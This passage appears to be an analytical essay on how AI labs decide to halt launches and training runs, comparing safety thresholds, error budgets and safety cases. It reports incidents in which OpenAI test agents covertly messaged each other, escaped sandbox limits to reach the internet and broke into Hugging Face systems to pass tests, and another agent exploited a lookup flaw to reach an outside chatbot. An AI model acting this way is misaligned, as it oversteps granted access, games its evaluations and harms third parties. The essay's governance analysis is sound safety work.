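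Anyone who sets a capability threshold still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They treat the risk below the threshold as tolerable with existing safeguards, usually without saying how large that risk might be. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related abilities. Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, so a model that appears to be below a threshold may already be above it.

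Ziosi and colleagues note that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses particular risks. A lab could do the same even with poor estimates. It could publish the probability of disaster it is prepared to accept, along with a wide range for its current estimate, and use both to set its capability thresholds. The two teams could then test against those thresholds before a launch, and people outside the lab could see the risk tolerance behind them and object to it.

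## Who can stop a launch or a training run at an AI lab

A lab that has agreed on its capability thresholds still needs someone who can enforce them when colleagues have a model ready to ship. Safety teams mostly have less power to enforce limits than Google's SREs. But OpenAI halted parts of its research three times between July and October 2026, which gives some evidence of how a lab decides to stop.

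### What safety teams can refuse

Labs publish little about how they evaluate their staff, but a capabilities team's successes are easy to see in benchmark scores, launches and revenue. A safety team's successes are harder to see because they are incidents that didn't happen, and colleagues can always say that those incidents wouldn't have happened anyway. Software operators had the same difficulty showing the value of their work before error budgets.

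Capabilities researchers know how they trained a model and which behaviour they rewarded, while safety testers know what it does when someone tries to misuse it. How much the testers learn depends on how much time they have. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4.

Unlike the SREs' threat to withdraw, a safety team's threat would work only if the lab required the team's tests before shipping a model. Otherwise, the testers' departure would just make it easier for the capabilities team to ship. Individuals can also resign and speak publicly. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, lists resignations and former researchers' warnings among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious tone that September. But each person can resign only once, and the lab loses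 someone who understood the risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the favourable metrics. It began to withdraw the update three days after the launch and admitted that launching had been the wrong call.

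The testers' hunch was right, despite the misleading metrics. An error budget would have helped only if someone had been counting flattering answers, which aren't recorded as errors and which users may enjoy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative doubts even when the metrics look good. This is probably an improvement, but it brings back the arguments about judgement that Google wanted to avoid.

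### Formal powers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

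The safety team therefore can't refuse a launch. OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, decide whether to launch. Thurgood's chief technology officer also makes the final decision, but only when people dispute an agreed calculation.

The advisory group does have the final say on a smaller matter, the disclosure of safety incidents. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's current safeguards, any employee can propose a disclosure, and the group decides if staff disagree.

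OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports that any such change must not increase the overall level of risk. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI could argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once one is available elsewhere. Adjusting the requirements for this reason would be like letting a team loosen its SLO because a competitor's service had become less reliable, except that an unsafe model may harm people who aren't anyone's customers.

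Other labs have written conditions for stopping too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early comparison of three policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that the world might become less safe if the more careful labs stopped and the others continued. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant capability threshold. It also calls for a review before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

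### The July break-in

The first stoppage of 2026 followed an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could use an internal service to install software packages. From May, during training, agents used that service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

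An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Engineers opened a security incident the next day, fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for anything that would help them pass the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began to stop the tests.

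The engineers had responded to the crash much as they would to any outage, by getting the service working and carrying on. That is reasonable if reliability is the only concern. The leaders in charge of the response didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

Launch rules wouldn't have prevented the break-in either. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's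 systems.

### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) describes this as the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

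OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. It cited Astra and the break-in as reasons. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI also announced a rule for stopping individual runs. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that the model is dangerous.

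Monitoring is now required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This gives the people who run the monitoring some of the leverage that SREs have, since a run can't go ahead without them. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. With a fixed supply of computing power, a lab would have to do about a sixth less of the monitored work (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). Capabilities researchers would notice this reduction every day, whether or not the monitors found anything.

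### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a flaw in how its training environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run. If this alert was in the highest category, the company missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

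TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that a kill switch failed. Staff with the authority to stop a run also need equipment that works. OpenAI later introduced a central system for this purpose, and its *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down.

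The three stoppages differed in scope:

| Stoppage | What stopped | What continued | What allowed work to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the July break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Runs without those abilities | A check of each run, with tighter controls |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run and many Astra runs for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations; Astra work that already met the new security standard | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence that the models behave as intended |
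| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | An investigation of the cause and new blocks in two independent layers |

### How the stoppages compare with a freeze

OpenAI stopped work in July and September because something had already gone wrong, not because a count of smaller failures had reached a limit. Smaller failures had occurred, though. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to probe the limits of tools and search for hidden files had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. An error budget for such attempts might have stopped that run, but OpenAI measured them only afterwards.

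The August pause is closer to a freeze because OpenAI had published the rule beforehand. But people could disagree about when the rule applied, which they can't do about whether a game has exceeded 1,000 errors. On 25 July, almost two weeks before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, Fortune reported that some AI safety experts thought the models in the break-in might already have crossed the company's red lines.

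OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Some training and evaluation continued under the new security standard, and the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It was still writing the standard that would let the rest resume. That standard may have been strict, but error budgets are meant to settle the terms before anyone is waiting to launch. Astra was on the market by 11 September.

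The 30-minute rule resembles an error budget more than any of the three pauses does. It sets a number in advance, and the people on call can apply it without asking an executive. But it is narrower, because it stops one activity and doesn't set how many such alerts should stop a whole research programme. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this had been unclear.

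### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A lab that announces that a model is too dangerous to develop normally is also telling customers that the model is powerful.

Another possible motive is a shortage of computing power. Siddiqui reported that when Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with employees in September, OpenAI had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra. A company short of computing power might not mind training less for a while.

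OpenAI replies that the stoppages set back its work. It wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later described the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive sacrifice. It hasn't given a figure for either. Still, a company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to hold back its largest planned training run, or to publish embarrassing details such as the warning it had missed in May. Its motives were probably mixed. An error budget makes motives less important, because anyone who can see the error count can tell whether a freeze was due.

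### Safety cases

An error budget permits launches until failures accumulate, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give evidence that a system is safe before getting permission to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note its history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the development of AI systems as well as their deployment.

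The difference between an error budget and a safety case matters most when there is little evidence that a model is safe or unsafe. Under an error budget, a new model that has caused no failures may launch, but under a safety case it has to wait until the capabilities team finds the missing evidence. A safety case suits failures too serious for a lab to learn about by experience, but would be excessive for minor ones such as a faulty profile picture.

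OpenAI moved towards this approach during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

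OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The move to staff use is a large step because it can give the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

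This closes much of the gap that the July break-in exposed, because the checks now begin before anyone plans a launch. It doesn't settle who judges the evidence. The lab writes the safety case, and under OpenAI's framework the company's leaders can accept an argument that the safety team finds weak. Unlike an error budget, which rewards developers for causing fewer errors, a safety case that needs approval rewards them for writing a persuasive document. Reviewers could also ask for more evidence indefinitely, as Google's engineers could with their launch checklist.

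### Competition between labs

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and noted that neither company was stopping. By mid-September the two companies seemed closer. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both thought AI development needed to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

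Some of the people who build the models also want to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, was signed by 1,171 employees of several labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. A capabilities researcher may therefore agree with the safety team about the danger and still oppose a pause that rivals won't join.

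On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, suggests a series of thresholds. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model reaches a threshold, labs could combine several tests with perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

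Labs can calculate perplexity before a model has harmed anyone, but it measures general ability and can't show whether safeguards work. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it, which are the terms most likely to cause disagreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already warned in October that getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult.

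A shared threshold could work a little like an error budget that several Google teams share. Each lab would have a reason to watch the others, and a safety team could point to a rule that also applied to its employer's rivals. But Google's teams share a monitoring system and a manager who can settle disputes, and rival labs have neither. The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools.
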